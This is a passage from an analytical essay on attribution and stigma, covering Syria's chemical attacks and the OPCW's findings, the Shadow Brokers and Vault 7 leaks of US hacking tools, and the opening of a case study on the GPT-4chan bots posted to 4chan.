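The second dissenter, the chemist Brendan Whelan, had worked on the FFM's first draft. In June 2018 he complained to managers that an edited version overstated the evidence for chlorine. He argued that chlorinated compounds had turned up only in trace amounts, and that the symptoms seen in videos and described by witnesses did not match chlorine poisoning. The OPCW replied that Whelan had left in August 2018, before most of the analysis was done. But in its final report the mission conceded that it could not link the symptoms precisely to a particular chemical.

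Much of what the OPCW said about the two men concerned their status and their breaches of confidentiality, which have no bearing on whether they were right. The IIT gave a fuller answer in 2023, after a new investigation with its own experts. It concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that chlorine from one of them had killed 43 people. The OPCW commissioned this work too, so it will not satisfy those who distrust the organisation. However, the case for the sarin attacks on Ltamenah does not depend on the findings about Douma.

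### From the air force to the people in command

The IIT has identified an air force and some of its units, but has had more difficulty identifying the people who gave the orders. It learned that the high command had delegated the authority to use chlorine to commanders in the field by the time of the Kafr Zeita attack, but it could not establish who ordered that attack. Officers' names are also blacked out in the public version of its report. Only member states can read them, in a classified annex, so any disgrace from the published report falls mainly on the institution.

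New evidence may fill part of this gap. Assad said in April 2017 that Syria had given up all its chemical weapons. Fadel Abdulghany, who heads a Syrian human rights group, reports in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* that in May 2026 inspectors and the new authorities recovered more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs from undeclared sites, along with sarin ingredients, hexamine and thousands of pages of documents. Syria also detained 18 suspects, some of them major generals. Abdulghany considers the hexamine especially important. Hexamine alone would prove little, since campers burn it as stove fuel, but an innocent explanation is much harder to accept when it is found with sarin ingredients and aerial bombs.

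In October 2026 the new government gave the OPCW about 100,000 more documents on the old programme, the state news agency reported (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). Abdulghany explains that to convict an official, prosecutors would have to prove that the official knew of the stockpile, helped to conceal it or ordered its use.

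## Whether being named restrained the Syrian government

The chemical attacks had been over for about seven years when Syria's new authorities began to arrest suspects. If naming the government helped to end the attacks, their timing should show some trace of it. The fullest record comes from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin, whose researchers collected 519 reports of chemical attacks and accepted 349 of them.

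### How GPPi counted the attacks

The researchers could not visit the sites, so they relied on public material and on evidence that partner organisations shared. As Lütkefend and Schneider explain in *Methodology* (2020), they sorted their sources into four tiers. They ranked UN and OPCW investigators highest, followed by people who worked at the scene, such as doctors and rescue workers, then news media and human rights organisations, and last social media posts.

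The researchers then scored each report from 0 to 3 and left out those that scored 0. A score of 1 ("credibly substantiated") required one source from the scene or two from the media tier. A 2 ("established") required two sources from the scene, or one from the scene and two from the media tier. A 3 ("comprehensively confirmed") required still more evidence, such as confirmation by UN or OPCW investigators. When the researchers could not tell whether several impacts belonged to one attack, they counted them as one.

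If official investigators or groups at the scene had already determined who was responsible for an attack, GPPi accepted their conclusion. The researchers grouped the remaining attacks by type of munition, and then by details such as the chemical and the method of delivery. In each group they looked for a "hinge case", an attack they could attribute with little extra work, and blamed the same party for the others. For example, proof that a government helicopter dropped one chlorine cylinder with unusual fins would be good reason to blame the government for other cylinders with those fins. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake about one hinge case would spread to every attack in its group. The method also relies on findings by the JIM and the IIT, so it will not persuade anyone who rejects them.

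*The Fall of the Syrian Regime*, by Honeyman, Heslop and MacIntyre, breaks down the 349 attacks. GPPi attributed 334 to the Syrian government and eight to Islamic State, and could not identify the culprit in the other seven. Of the government's 334 attacks, 155 have the highest level of confidence, 69 the middle level and 110 the lowest. Chlorine accounts for 225 of them. Only 16 involved sarin, but they caused 1,603 of the 1,935 recorded deaths. Sarin attacks killed about 100 people each on average, and chlorine attacks about one.

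The chemical is unidentified in 92 of the attacks, and the delivery method is unknown in nearly half of all the attacks. Even so, 155 attacks remain after excluding everything below the highest level of confidence.

### The attacks and the events around them

The first attack in the dataset was in Homs on 23 December 2012, four months after President Barack Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a "red line". On 21 August 2013, sarin killed more than 1,000 people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, the government joined the Convention and surrendered its declared stockpile. The attacks then paused. *The Syrian Regime's Approach to Chemical Warfare* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2020) dates the turning point to the spring of 2014 in northern Hama, where the government began a campaign of chlorine attacks on opposition towns that lasted about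 four years.

| Date | Event | Attacks that followed |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2013 | Ghouta attack, American threat of air strikes, Syria joins the Convention | A lull, then chlorine attacks in northern Hama from spring 2014 |
| March 2015 | Rebels capture the city of Idlib | The highest monthly total of the war, in May |
| August 2015 | The Security Council creates the JIM | Chlorine attacks continue |
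| August 2016 | The JIM blames the government for the first time | Chlorine at Kafr Zeita on 1 October |
| April 2017 | American missiles hit an airbase after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun | Chlorine at Saraqib in February 2018 and Douma in April 2018 |
| April 2018 | The United States, Britain and France bomb government sites; Eastern Ghouta surrenders | The chlorine campaign winds down |
| June 2018 | OPCW members vote to name culprits | The last recorded attack, at Kbanah on 19 May 2019 |
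| April 2020 | The IIT publishes its first report | None on record |

The attacks of 2016 and 2017 are hard to reconcile with the claim that attribution deters. The air force dropped chlorine on Kafr Zeita about five weeks after the JIM first blamed the government. In January 2017 the United States imposed sanctions on 18 senior Syrian officials, citing the JIM's findings. Within three months the air force had attacked Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun with sarin, which is far deadlier than the chlorine in those findings.

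The IIT's reports could not have restrained anyone in this war, because the first came out almost eleven months after the last recorded attack. The June 2018 vote to create the team could have served as a warning, since commanders then knew that somebody would again be naming culprits, but the attack on Kbanah took place eleven months later.

Schneider and Lütkefend point out that about 90 percent of the 349 attacks happened after Ghouta. That share mostly reflects how long the war went on, so it doesn't show that the threats and the disarmament deal achieved nothing. Roughly 35 attacks fell in the eight months before Ghouta and the other 314 in the 69 months after it, which is between four and five a month in both periods. The early rate was probably higher than recorded, because foreign donors only began to invest consistently in Syrian first responders' ability to detect chemical attacks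 after Ghouta. The true rate may therefore have fallen after 2013.

### Why the timing cannot settle the matter

The government used gas where it was fighting hard, so the number of attacks rose and fell with the war. Attacks peaked in May 2015, two months after the government lost Idlib city. The sarin attacks of March and April 2017 coincided with a rebel offensive in northern Hama and the government's counterattack. Honeyman and colleagues compare the attacks with the major offensives in this way but decline to infer causes from the overlap.

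As the government retook territory, it had fewer places left to attack with gas. The governorate around Damascus accounts for 95 of its 334 attacks, more than any other, and the besieged enclave of Eastern Ghouta had the highest concentration of verified attacks. That enclave surrendered shortly after the attack on Douma in April 2018. The Western air strikes came the same month, and the vote to name culprits came ten weeks later. Any drop in attacks after the spring of 2018 could be due to the surrender, the air strikes or the vote.

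Investigations also tended to follow bad periods. The Security Council created the JIM three months after the worst month of the war. Quieter months usually follow one that bad, whatever diplomats do, so a simple comparison of attacks before and after the JIM's creation would wrongly attribute some of this natural decline to the investigators.

A better test would compare places where outsiders were likely to learn of an attack with places where they were unlikely to. If fear of blame restrained the government, it should have used gas more freely where nobody could report it. Islamic State restricted phones and independent organisations in the areas it held, and Lütkefend and Schneider suspect that government forces repeatedly used chemical weapons there in 2016 and 2017. But those restrictions also kept most such attacks out of the dataset, so nobody can make the comparison.

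### How denial worked

The Syrian government rejected every finding against it, and Russia supported it. Their claims that investigators were biased or used sloppy methods did not have to convince most governments, because Russia needed only a presentable reason for its vetoes. After a Russian veto closed the JIM, there were no new findings against the Syrian government until 2020.

Russia had no veto at the OPCW, but denial could still help governments that preferred to stay out of the quarrel. In the April 2021 vote on whether to punish Syria, 87 members were in favour, 15 were against and 34 abstained. The motion passed easily because abstentions do not count towards the required two-thirds majority. But more than a third of the governments that took part had declined to support it, even though official investigators had repeatedly blamed the Syrian government for using gas. Some may have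 doubted the evidence, while others wanted to keep on good terms with Russia. As long as the facts were officially in dispute, governments that were protecting their relations with Russia could appear to have doubts about the evidence.

Denying the attacks also exposed the Syrian government to a formal penalty. In July 2020, three months after the IIT's first report, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare any others it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. The government could hardly comply while insisting it had no such weapons. Syria completed none of these measures in time, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Under the Convention, members may suspend the rights of a state that fails to correct a breach when asked.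 By refusing to admit to three past attacks, Syria had put itself in continuing breach, and its failure to complete the measures became part of the legal basis for the penalty of 2021.

### What being named cost

The penalty took away Syria's right to vote at the OPCW, stand for election to its Executive Council and hold office in it. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) notes that no member state had ever received such a sanction. Syria remained a member, though, and Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* adds that it could still attend meetings and submit documents. Syria had already been losing the important votes, and Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the measure largely symbolic.

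The economic and legal penalties were potentially more serious. After Khan Shaykhun, the United States added 271 employees of the Syrian research centre behind the chemical programme to its sanctions list. But Western governments had been imposing sanctions on Syria since 2011 over its violent repression of protests, so the findings about gas added only a little. In November 2023, French judges issued an arrest warrant for Bashar al-Assad over the chemical attacks of August 2013. France's highest court annulled the warrant in July 2025 because Assad had been a sitting head of state when it was issued. Investigating judges then issued a new warrant, since he was no longer in office.

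Syria's neighbours penalised the government even less. The Arab League had suspended Syria in 2011 over the same repression, but it readmitted Assad's government in May 2023, less than four months after the IIT published its report on Douma. The neighbours had other reasons to restore relations, including concerns about refugees and drug smuggling, and the stigma of the IIT's finding did not outweigh them, however sound the attribution was.

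### What the findings have been good for since 2024

The rebels who overthrew Assad in December 2024 had good reason to expose the old government's weapons. In February 2025 they received the OPCW's Director-General in Damascus, along with the first member of the IIT to enter Syria, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026). Assad had declared 26 sites, but the inspectors already had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. Of the 26 questions they had raised about Syria's original declaration since 2014, 19 were still unresolved.

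In May 2026, at sites Assad had never declared, they found bombs and rockets that have since become evidence against his officials. The next month the new government added previously omitted facilities, munitions and storage sites to Syria's declaration. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to the UN disarmament chief in L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such destruction since 2014. The destruction of the first chemical missile followed in November, as Shatta reported in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

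Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after the authorities had told the OPCW about it, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Destroying munitions removes a hazard, but it can also hinder justice by eliminating evidence, so Abdulghany wants inspectors to document the sites and preserve samples first.

The OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026 by consensus, in a decision that 67 states sponsored. Syria had still not completed the measures that members had demanded in 2020, so they first had to create a special procedure that let the Council consider partial progress. Although Syria was legally the same state with the same obligations, other governments treated the disgrace as Assad's. The International Partnership against Impunity for the Use of Chemical Weapons (2026), a group of mostly Western governments, referred to the "Assad-era"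 air force when it condemned the attack on Kafr Zeita. This gives a new government a strong incentive to open the archives, because it can improve its own reputation by exposing its predecessor.

The roughly 100,000 documents that Syria handed over cover the manufacture, storage and transport of the agents. The head of a Syrian documentation centre, quoted by Jeles, said the documents also show who gave the orders, which the IIT has struggled to establish. The same official said more than 135 attacks remain under investigation and Syria has supplied witness lists that the IIT requested.

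Trials over chemical attacks are still being prepared. In May 2026 Syria announced the arrest of a former general over alleged involvement in a chemical attack near Damascus in August 2013 (AFP, 2026). On 11 August a Damascus court sentenced Assad to death in his absence, along with his brother Maher and seven security officers. But New Lines Magazine's *Syrian Torture Survivors Respond to Death Sentences for Assad and Others* (2026) dates the crimes to 2011, the year before the first recorded chemical attack, so the verdict was not based on the findings about gas. The court had still not published its reasoning in November, an omission Abdulghany (2026) criticises in *A Verdict with No Public Record*. Human Rights Watch's *Syria’s First and Future Trials for Assad-Era Crimes* (2026) questions whether Syria's legal system can deliver independent and impartial justice.

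In *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* (2026), Abdulghany urges prosecutors to bring chemical weapons charges only where they can identify a specific incident and have evidence for it. The official findings may be most useful here, since each covers a specific attack. In *Syria's chemical weapons victims* (2026), Ali reports that Syrian lawyers and human rights advocates were still calling for accountability and for reparations to the victims on 1 December 2026.

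### What ended the attacks

There is a good case that attribution failed to restrain the government during the war years. The JIM and the IIT together blamed the government for ten attacks, about 3 percent of the 334 in the dataset, and published only four of those findings before the attacks stopped. The quickest finding, on Khan Shaykhun, took more than six months, and the one on Kafr Zeita took more than nine years. An officer about to lose a town had little reason to worry about a small chance of a critical report several years later. Because much of the world already believed that the government used gas, each further attack added little to its disgrace.

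Attribution may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without it, but force and military success explain more of the pattern. The United States struck Syria with missiles within three days of the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and neither the JIM nor the IIT has blamed the government for any later sarin attack. If the missiles deterred anything, it was only the use of sarin, because the air force went on using chlorine and killed dozens of people with it at Douma a year later.

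Military success cannot be the whole explanation either, because the rebels still held Idlib. In December 2019 the government launched a major offensive there, the kind of fighting in which it had used gas before, and GPPi recorded no chemical attack. With Russian air support, the army may no longer have needed chlorine. The government may also have feared a third round of Western air strikes. Or it may have been wary of the IIT, which had started work in June 2019, a few weeks after the last recorded attack. That timing is the best evidence that attribution restrained the government, but it is a single coincidence, and the other two explanations fit it equally well.

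Supporters of the investigations can answer that the reports could never have stopped Assad during the war, and that they were valuable for the record they preserved. The events of 2025 and 2026 support much of this. The inspectors knew what to ask for when the archives opened, and the OPCW had kept its evidence for prosecutors. But the reports did nothing to open the archives. Honeyman and colleagues attribute Assad's fall to a rebel offensive that came while Russia was occupied in Ukraine, and Hezbollah and Iran with Israel. If he had survived it, the archives would still be closed, and more governments would probably have followed the Arab League.

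A ruler who expects to stay in power therefore has little to fear from a record that matters only after he falls, but his subordinates have more reason to worry. Assad escaped, but Syria has detained generals, and a colonel ordered to load a gas cylinder in a future war may remember them. This is the most plausible way for slow attribution to deter anyone, and it depends on investigators recording the names of individuals as well as units. Convictions for specific attacks would make the threat much more credible.

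### Whether the denials show that stigma had some hold

A government that saw nothing shameful in using gas could have defended it openly, as Germany once did. On Price's view of norms, a false denial affirms the rule, because the liar accepts that the act would be disgraceful and disputes only the facts.

But denial is easy, and Assad's government denied a great deal. In a BBC interview in February 2015, Assad also denied that his army used barrel bombs, crude explosives that no treaty bans by name. If the government habitually lied about its weapons, its lies about gas reveal little about any special stigma. It also had a practical reason to lie, because the United States had threatened to bomb it for using gas, so its denials may have reflected fear of punishment rather than shame.

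The government's choice of weapon is better evidence, because it meant using a less effective one. The attacks of 2017 proved that the government had secretly kept the ability to make sarin after 2013, yet it used chlorine in the great majority of its attacks. This was partly because chlorine was cheap and easy to obtain. But chlorine also killed so few people that most attacks, as Schneider and Lütkefend observe, went almost unnoticed amid the daily violence. An army that cared only about military effect would probably have used sarin more often, so the government seems to have limited itself to attacks that outsiders could overlook.

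It may have done so out of fear of air strikes rather than disgrace. Even then, the stigma on gas mattered, because it helps to explain why there were air strikes to fear. The United States and its allies attacked Assad's government twice over gas but otherwise avoided fighting it, although its forces killed far more people with ordinary bombs and bullets. Both times, they struck before official investigators had named a culprit. The 2017 missiles landed six months before the JIM blamed the government for Khan Shaykhun, and the 2018 missiles landed nearly five years before the IIT's report on Douma. Stigma could thus restrain the government somewhat through the anger of states that had bombers and were satisfied with their own intelligence.

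This restraint affected how the government used gas much more than whether it used gas at all. In the last attack on record, at Kbanah, its forces fired chlorine rockets at dug-in rebels on a remote front. The American Secretary of State did not confirm the attack until four months later.

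## Two leaks of government hacking tools, the Shadow Brokers and Vault 7

Investigators could trace gas attacks in Syria partly because a bomb leaves debris and a helicopter needs an airbase. Stealing a computer file leaves much less evidence, since a thief can copy it without disturbing the original and publish it from anywhere. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and WikiLeaks, a website for leaked documents, published tools stolen from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) under the name Vault 7. The man who leaked the CIA's tools received a 40-year prison sentence, but nobody has publicly identified the Shadow Brokers.

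### The Shadow Brokers

The Shadow Brokers appeared on Twitter on 13 August 2016 with free samples and an encrypted file to auction. The group said it had hacked the "Equation Group", the Russian security firm Kaspersky's name for the NSA's hackers, and asked for at least a million bitcoin. By the end of October, 69 bids had raised just over two bitcoin, or about $1,400, according to Fortune (2016). The auction was probably a ruse, according to *Ghost hackers* (2026), a retrospective on the case, because the group later gave many of the tools away. On 8 April 2017 it published the password to files it had posted the previous year, in a message objecting to the American missile strike on a Syrian airbase after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. Six days later it released more tools, including one called EternalBlue.

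Researchers soon judged the tools genuine. Some of the tools shared names with programs in the documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked in 2013.

Russia was the obvious suspect. Bruce Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, argued by elimination that the culprit was a state both able to hack the NSA and willing to publish the results. He reasoned that Israel and France had the ability but would not risk American anger, while North Korea and Iran probably lacked the skill. That left Russia and China, and China was trying to improve its relations with Washington. The timing also pointed to Russia, because the first post came during the dispute over Russian hacking of the Democratic Party. Popular Science's *Who Hacked The NSA?* reported Snowden's interpretation that somebody was warning the United States that its own past hacks could be exposed.

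American officials also noted that the material was released slowly over many months, as Russian hackers had done with the Democrats' emails. There was also a plausible explanation for how the tools were stolen. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core* describes an NSA software developer who took hacking tools home, where Russian hackers stole them from his computer.

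Other evidence suggested an insider. The group had complete tool kits, which an employee could have carried out on a thumb drive. When Jake Williams, a security consultant, wrote about the group on his company's blog, it replied that he had once belonged to the NSA's hacking unit, which he had never disclosed, and posted technical details of operations he had carried out. The group's posts were in almost comically broken English but showed a close knowledge of American politics. But some of the leaked files were unrelated to the tool kits and seemed to date from different times, so a single trip with a thumb drive cannot explain the whole leak.

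For a while the best-known suspect was Harold Martin, an NSA contractor. In 2016 the FBI found his house, shed and car full of classified material, including much of what the Shadow Brokers had. But the group kept posting while he was in custody, and it signed its messages cryptographically, which makes an impostor unlikely. Officials did not believe he had deliberately supplied the files. In 2019 a court sentenced him to nine years for keeping secret material, but prosecutors never charged him over the leak.

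Researchers later discovered that Chinese hackers had used some of the tools 14 months before the Shadow Brokers released them. In *Leaked NSA Hacking Tools*, Schneier wondered whether China and Russia had each stolen the tools or one had stolen them from the other, and doubted that anybody knew. It is also possible that an insider took the files and a foreign state published them. A Russian operation is still the most widely credited explanation, but *Ghost hackers* found that after ten years nobody had been charged over the leak.

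### What others did with EternalBlue

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. An intruder could use it to break into one machine after another on the same network, without anybody opening an attachment. Microsoft had issued a patch on 14 March 2017, a month before the leak, and some observers suspect that the NSA had warned the company. Many organisations had not installed the patch when others used the tool.

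In May 2017 a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries, according to MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017). WannaCry encrypted their files and demanded a ransom, and British hospitals had to turn patients away. A British hacker, Marcus Hutchins, ended the attack by triggering a "kill switch" he had found in the code.

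Security researchers linked WannaCry to North Korea almost at once, because its code overlapped with code from earlier North Korean attacks. Governments were slower to do so publicly, according to The Hill's *WH: Kim Jong Un behind massive WannaCry malware attack*. The press reported in June that the NSA blamed North Korea, but Britain did not publicly do the same until October, and the United States waited until December. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, explained that the harm from a mistaken accusation would have outweighed the benefit of a quick one.

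Bossert wanted to "name and shame" the North Koreans, but he conceded that the United States had little room left to put pressure on them (Fortune, 2017). American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, in 2018. North Korea was already an outcast, so even a well-founded accusation could add little stigma.

Russian hackers built EternalBlue into NotPetya, a destructive program they released on 27 June 2017. It spread far beyond its initial targets in Ukraine and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. An American hospital network lost its most critical computer systems for about a week. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and in October 2020 an American grand jury charged six officers of Russian military intelligence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment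 of Destructive Malware* alleges that four of them wrote parts of NotPetya. All six lived in Russia, where American courts could not reach them. Prosecutors also say the group attacked Georgian websites and the Georgian parliament's network in 2019, so the public accusation of 2018 had not stopped it.

Governments publicly named those behind both attacks within eight months, but they never named the people who had published the tool. This is partly because the attackers had carried out earlier operations. Investigators could compare WannaCry with earlier North Korean programs, much as they compared Syrian sarin with samples from the government's stockpile. The Shadow Brokers had no known earlier operations, and the code they published was the NSA's, so investigators couldn't use it to learn how the group wrote its own.

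### How the FBI found the source of Vault 7

WikiLeaks published the first CIA files on 7 March 2017 and had made 26 disclosures by November. The files described how the CIA hacked Apple and Android phones and tried to turn internet-connected televisions into listening devices.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* gives the prosecutors' account of the theft. Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA and had administered one of the servers used to build them. In March 2016, managers moved him to a different branch after he quarreled with another developer. The following month, he used his administrator powers to give himself access to a project they had removed him from. The CIA noticed, warned him and transferred those powers to another division, but Schulte had secretly left an administrator session open.

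On the evening of 20 April, after his colleagues had gone home, he used that session to restore his access and copy the entire archive from the backups. He then returned the system to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. From home, he sent the archive to WikiLeaks using software that hides a user's identity and location. He wiped his hard drives on 5 May.

These precautions could hide the file's route to WikiLeaks, but few people had access to the backups. The CIA already knew that Schulte had a grievance and had abused his privileges days before the theft. The FBI interviewed him and searched his flat in March 2017, the month publication began. The Shadow Brokers leak was harder to investigate because hundreds of people could have had access to the files, and the most recent files dated from 2013, about three years before they appeared.

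Until Schulte's name became public, outsiders made the usual presumption that Russia was responsible. In November 2017, eight months after the search of his flat, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser still called Russia the prime suspect for Vault 7. Baliga and colleagues' model predicts this effect, in which one country's aggression draws suspicion away from everybody else. The mistake is a reason for caution about the Shadow Brokers, since part of the case against Russia in that leak relies on the same presumption.

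In March 2020 a jury found Schulte guilty of contempt of court and lying to the FBI but could not agree on several of the espionage charges. He represented himself at the retrial and again denied being the source, according to The Dissenter's *Jury Finds Former CIA Programmer Guilty Of Leaking CIA Hacking Materials*. In July 2022 the jury convicted him on nine counts. The judge later threw out one of them, an obstruction count, Reuters reported in *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023). A third jury convicted him in September 2023 over child sexual abuse images that the FBI had found on his computer.

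On 1 February 2024 Judge Jesse Furman sentenced him to 40 years, mostly for the leak. According to *A record sentence in the 'Vault 7' leak case*, by the American press-freedom group RCFP, this was the longest sentence yet for disclosing defence secrets outside traditional espionage. Inner City Press reported that in July 2025, with an appeal pending, the judge refused to suspend a forfeiture order against him.

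### Who took the blame for the NSA's tools

With no known leaker to condemn, critics focused on the NSA, which had kept the flaw in Windows secret and then lost control of the tool that exploited it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to stealing Tomahawk missiles from the American military, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korea is blamed for global ransomware attack*. He argued that intelligence agencies should report such flaws so that companies can fix them. When Bossert blamed North Korea for WannaCry, reporters asked him about the American government's part in making the attack possible.

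The NSA's leaders faced few consequences for the loss. The director of national intelligence and the defence secretary both recommended removing the agency's director, Michael Rogers, to establish accountability. President Obama did not act on this, partly because the NSA was at the centre of the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election, and President Trump extended Rogers's term. The NSA avoided some embarrassment by never confirming that the tools were its own.

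Ordinary employees fared worse. The agency gave staff lie detector tests and suspended some of them while it searched for a traitor, and experienced hackers left for better-paid jobs. One of them said that Snowden had also damaged morale, "but at least we knew who he was." Such suspicion is unfair and weakens deterrence, because an employee who may lose their job over somebody else's leak has less to gain by being loyal. This is the effect of a high q in the condition for restraint.

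### Whether blaming the custodian helps

The custodian, the organisation that held the material, is a reasonable target for blame because it is identifiable and can change its behaviour, whereas condemning an unknown leaker achieves nothing. An agency that expects criticism for losing its tools has more reason to guard them and to keep fewer. The NSA said it already reported more than 90 percent of the flaws it found and kept only the most valuable. After the leaks, the Trump administration made the process for deciding which flaws to keep somewhat more transparent.

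However, such blame can also reward the leaker. Prosecutors say that Schulte wanted revenge on the CIA, and someone with that motive gains from headlines about the agency's incompetence. An agency that fears criticism may also keep quiet about a theft, which would give software makers less time to prepare a patch.

There is little sign that the criticism discredited government hacking for long. In July 2026 the NSA restored the name Tailored Access Operations, which its hacking unit had used when it built the leaked tools. *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit* (Martin Matishak, 2026) quotes a former employee who attributes the change partly to nostalgia for the unit's heyday. Hacking tools made for governments are still not reliably secured. 404 Media's *Government Hacking Tools Are Now in Criminals' Hands (with Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai)* (2026) describes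 an employee of Trenchant, a firm that makes such tools, who secretly sold some to a Russian company.

The worry that blaming custodians lets leakers go free is less convincing. The FBI and the NSA's own investigators were still hunting the Shadow Brokers 15 months after the first post, when the criticism was at its height. They failed for lack of evidence, and Microsoft's complaints did not hinder them. In Vault 7, both the leaker and the custodian could be blamed. Prosecutors gave a damning account of Schulte, but they also described an agency that caught an angry employee abusing his powers and then failed to notice that he still had them.

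### Whether leakers are disgraced

A prison sentence cannot make people despise a leaker. Phone owners learned something from Vault 7 about how governments could spy on them, and people who think the public should know such things may welcome the leak whatever they think of its source. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former CIA agent accused of sending classified information to WikiLeaks* records the prosecution as a leak case, placing it among matters of press freedom. Officials regard the leak as a betrayal and say it endangered CIA staff, cost the agency hundreds of millions of dollars and damaged its ability to spy on foreign adversaries. Fortune (2024) reported that Furman said he had "no doubt" the damage was massive.

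This disagreement is partly about values, so better evidence about who leaked the tools would not end it. Someone who thinks the CIA should not hold such tools will judge their exposure differently from someone who thinks they prevent terrorist attacks. Schulte is a poor test of how much disgrace a leak brings. He denied being the source, so he could hardly claim credit for the leak, and his conviction over child abuse images would repel most people who might otherwise have defended him.

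A hacker known as Phineas Fisher is a better example of a leaker whom some people honour. In 2014 Phineas Fisher published files from Gamma Group, a spyware maker, and a year later more than 400 gigabytes from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. The second leak contributed to Hacking Team's downfall. SC Media's *The enduring mystery of hacker Phineas Fisher* (2026) notes that the police have never identified the culprit, who has become a legend among hackers. A pseudonym lets a leaker be honoured without being identified, and the leaker can abandon the name if it falls into disgrace.

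Many admirers of Phineas Fisher may still disapprove of the Shadow Brokers. They may think that spyware companies deserved exposure but that nobody should have published a tool that others could use to shut down hospitals. The distinction is imperfect, since the Hacking Team files also included source code. But it suggests that hackers judge a leak by its target and consequences, and that few consider leaking disgraceful in itself.

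### How a state could publish through an invented persona

If the Shadow Brokers were Russian, they show how a state can release something dangerous without taking responsibility for it. The state needs a copy of the material, which its spies may steal or buy from an insider. It then invents a publisher with a motive of its own, such as greed, which an auction makes more believable. Odd grammar can disguise the writers' native language. The publisher can sign every message with the same cryptographic key to prove that they all come from the same source without revealing who it is.

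States do use such personas. In 2016 somebody calling himself Guccifer 2.0 claimed to have hacked the Democratic Party, and in 2018 American prosecutors said Russian military intelligence had operated the account. Many observers believe the Handala Hack Team, which has attacked Israeli and American organisations since 2023, is a front for Iran's intelligence ministry.

The victim may suspect a rival but be unable to prove it. A leaked file looks the same whether a spy or a disgruntled employee uploaded it, and everyone who has stolen a copy is a possible culprit. The leaker can also plant clues. We would expect angry posts about an air strike on Syria from a Russian agent, but also from an insider posing as one.

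Even a victim with proof may prefer to keep it secret. If the United States knew who was behind a leak from an intercepted conversation, publishing the intercept would alert the speakers, who could then change how they communicate. The American case against North Korea over WannaCry relied on classified information, and Cluley, in *USA blames North Korea for WannaCry ransomware outbreak*, complained that officials would not show their evidence. The victim may also fear that an accusation will provoke the release of whatever the persona still holds. A state behind a persona may therefore never face detailed official findings like those Assad's government had to deny.

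Suppose two rival governments promise not to publish each other's stolen tools. Breaking the promise would bring a gain of 10, and the disgrace of being blamed would bring a loss of 100. If tools appear online, audiences blame the rival with a probability of 0.6, whoever was responsible. A rival that keeps the promise may therefore be blamed for someone else's leak. If the chance of such a leak is 20 percent, the probability that a rival is blamed despite keeping the promise, q, is 0.12 (0.2 × 0.6). Breaking the promise then adds an expected loss of 48 ((0.6 − 0.12) × 100), well above the gain. If the chance is 90 percent, q rises to 0.54 and the added loss falls to 6, which is less than the gain, so the promise no longer restrains either government.

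Good security at each agency therefore makes such a promise more credible, because a government gains little by keeping its word if it will probably be blamed for somebody else's leak. This is another reason to hold custodians accountable. But security cannot help much if audiences rarely believe the accusation. If they blame a guilty rival only one time in twenty, the expected penalty for cheating is at most 5, even if nobody else leaks.

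Governments could add duties that others can check, so that the promise depends less on finding the culprit. For example, each could agree to warn software makers as soon as it learns that somebody has stolen a tool, since a patch makes the tool much less useful to publish. Proving that a rival broke the promise would still require evidence that the victim may not want the rival to see. A neutral body like the OPCW could examine the evidence in confidence, but the victim would have to trust that body with its intercepts and admit that the stolen tools were its own.

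## GPT-4chan, a release condemned under its maker's name

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher who explains AI papers on YouTube, presented his model GPT-4chan in a video under his own name and called it the worst AI ever. Attribution required no investigation, so the case shows what condemnation can do when the only open question is whether the act was disgraceful.

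### The model and the bots

4chan is a website where people post anonymously, and its "politically incorrect" board, /pol/, is notorious for racism and antisemitism. Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, had published an archive of the board for researchers, with 134.5 million posts in more than 3.3 million threads from June 2016 to November 2019. Kilcher used this archive to further train GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, until it wrote like the board's users. He could not easily have done this with OpenAI's better-known GPT-3, which had safeguards against such use.

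He then let the model post on /pol/ without disclosing that it was a machine. According to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), nine bots wrote about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, which Kilcher put at more than a tenth of the board's posts that day. Over several days, they wrote more than 30,000. Users were confused at first, but concluded from the number of posts that a bot was writing them.

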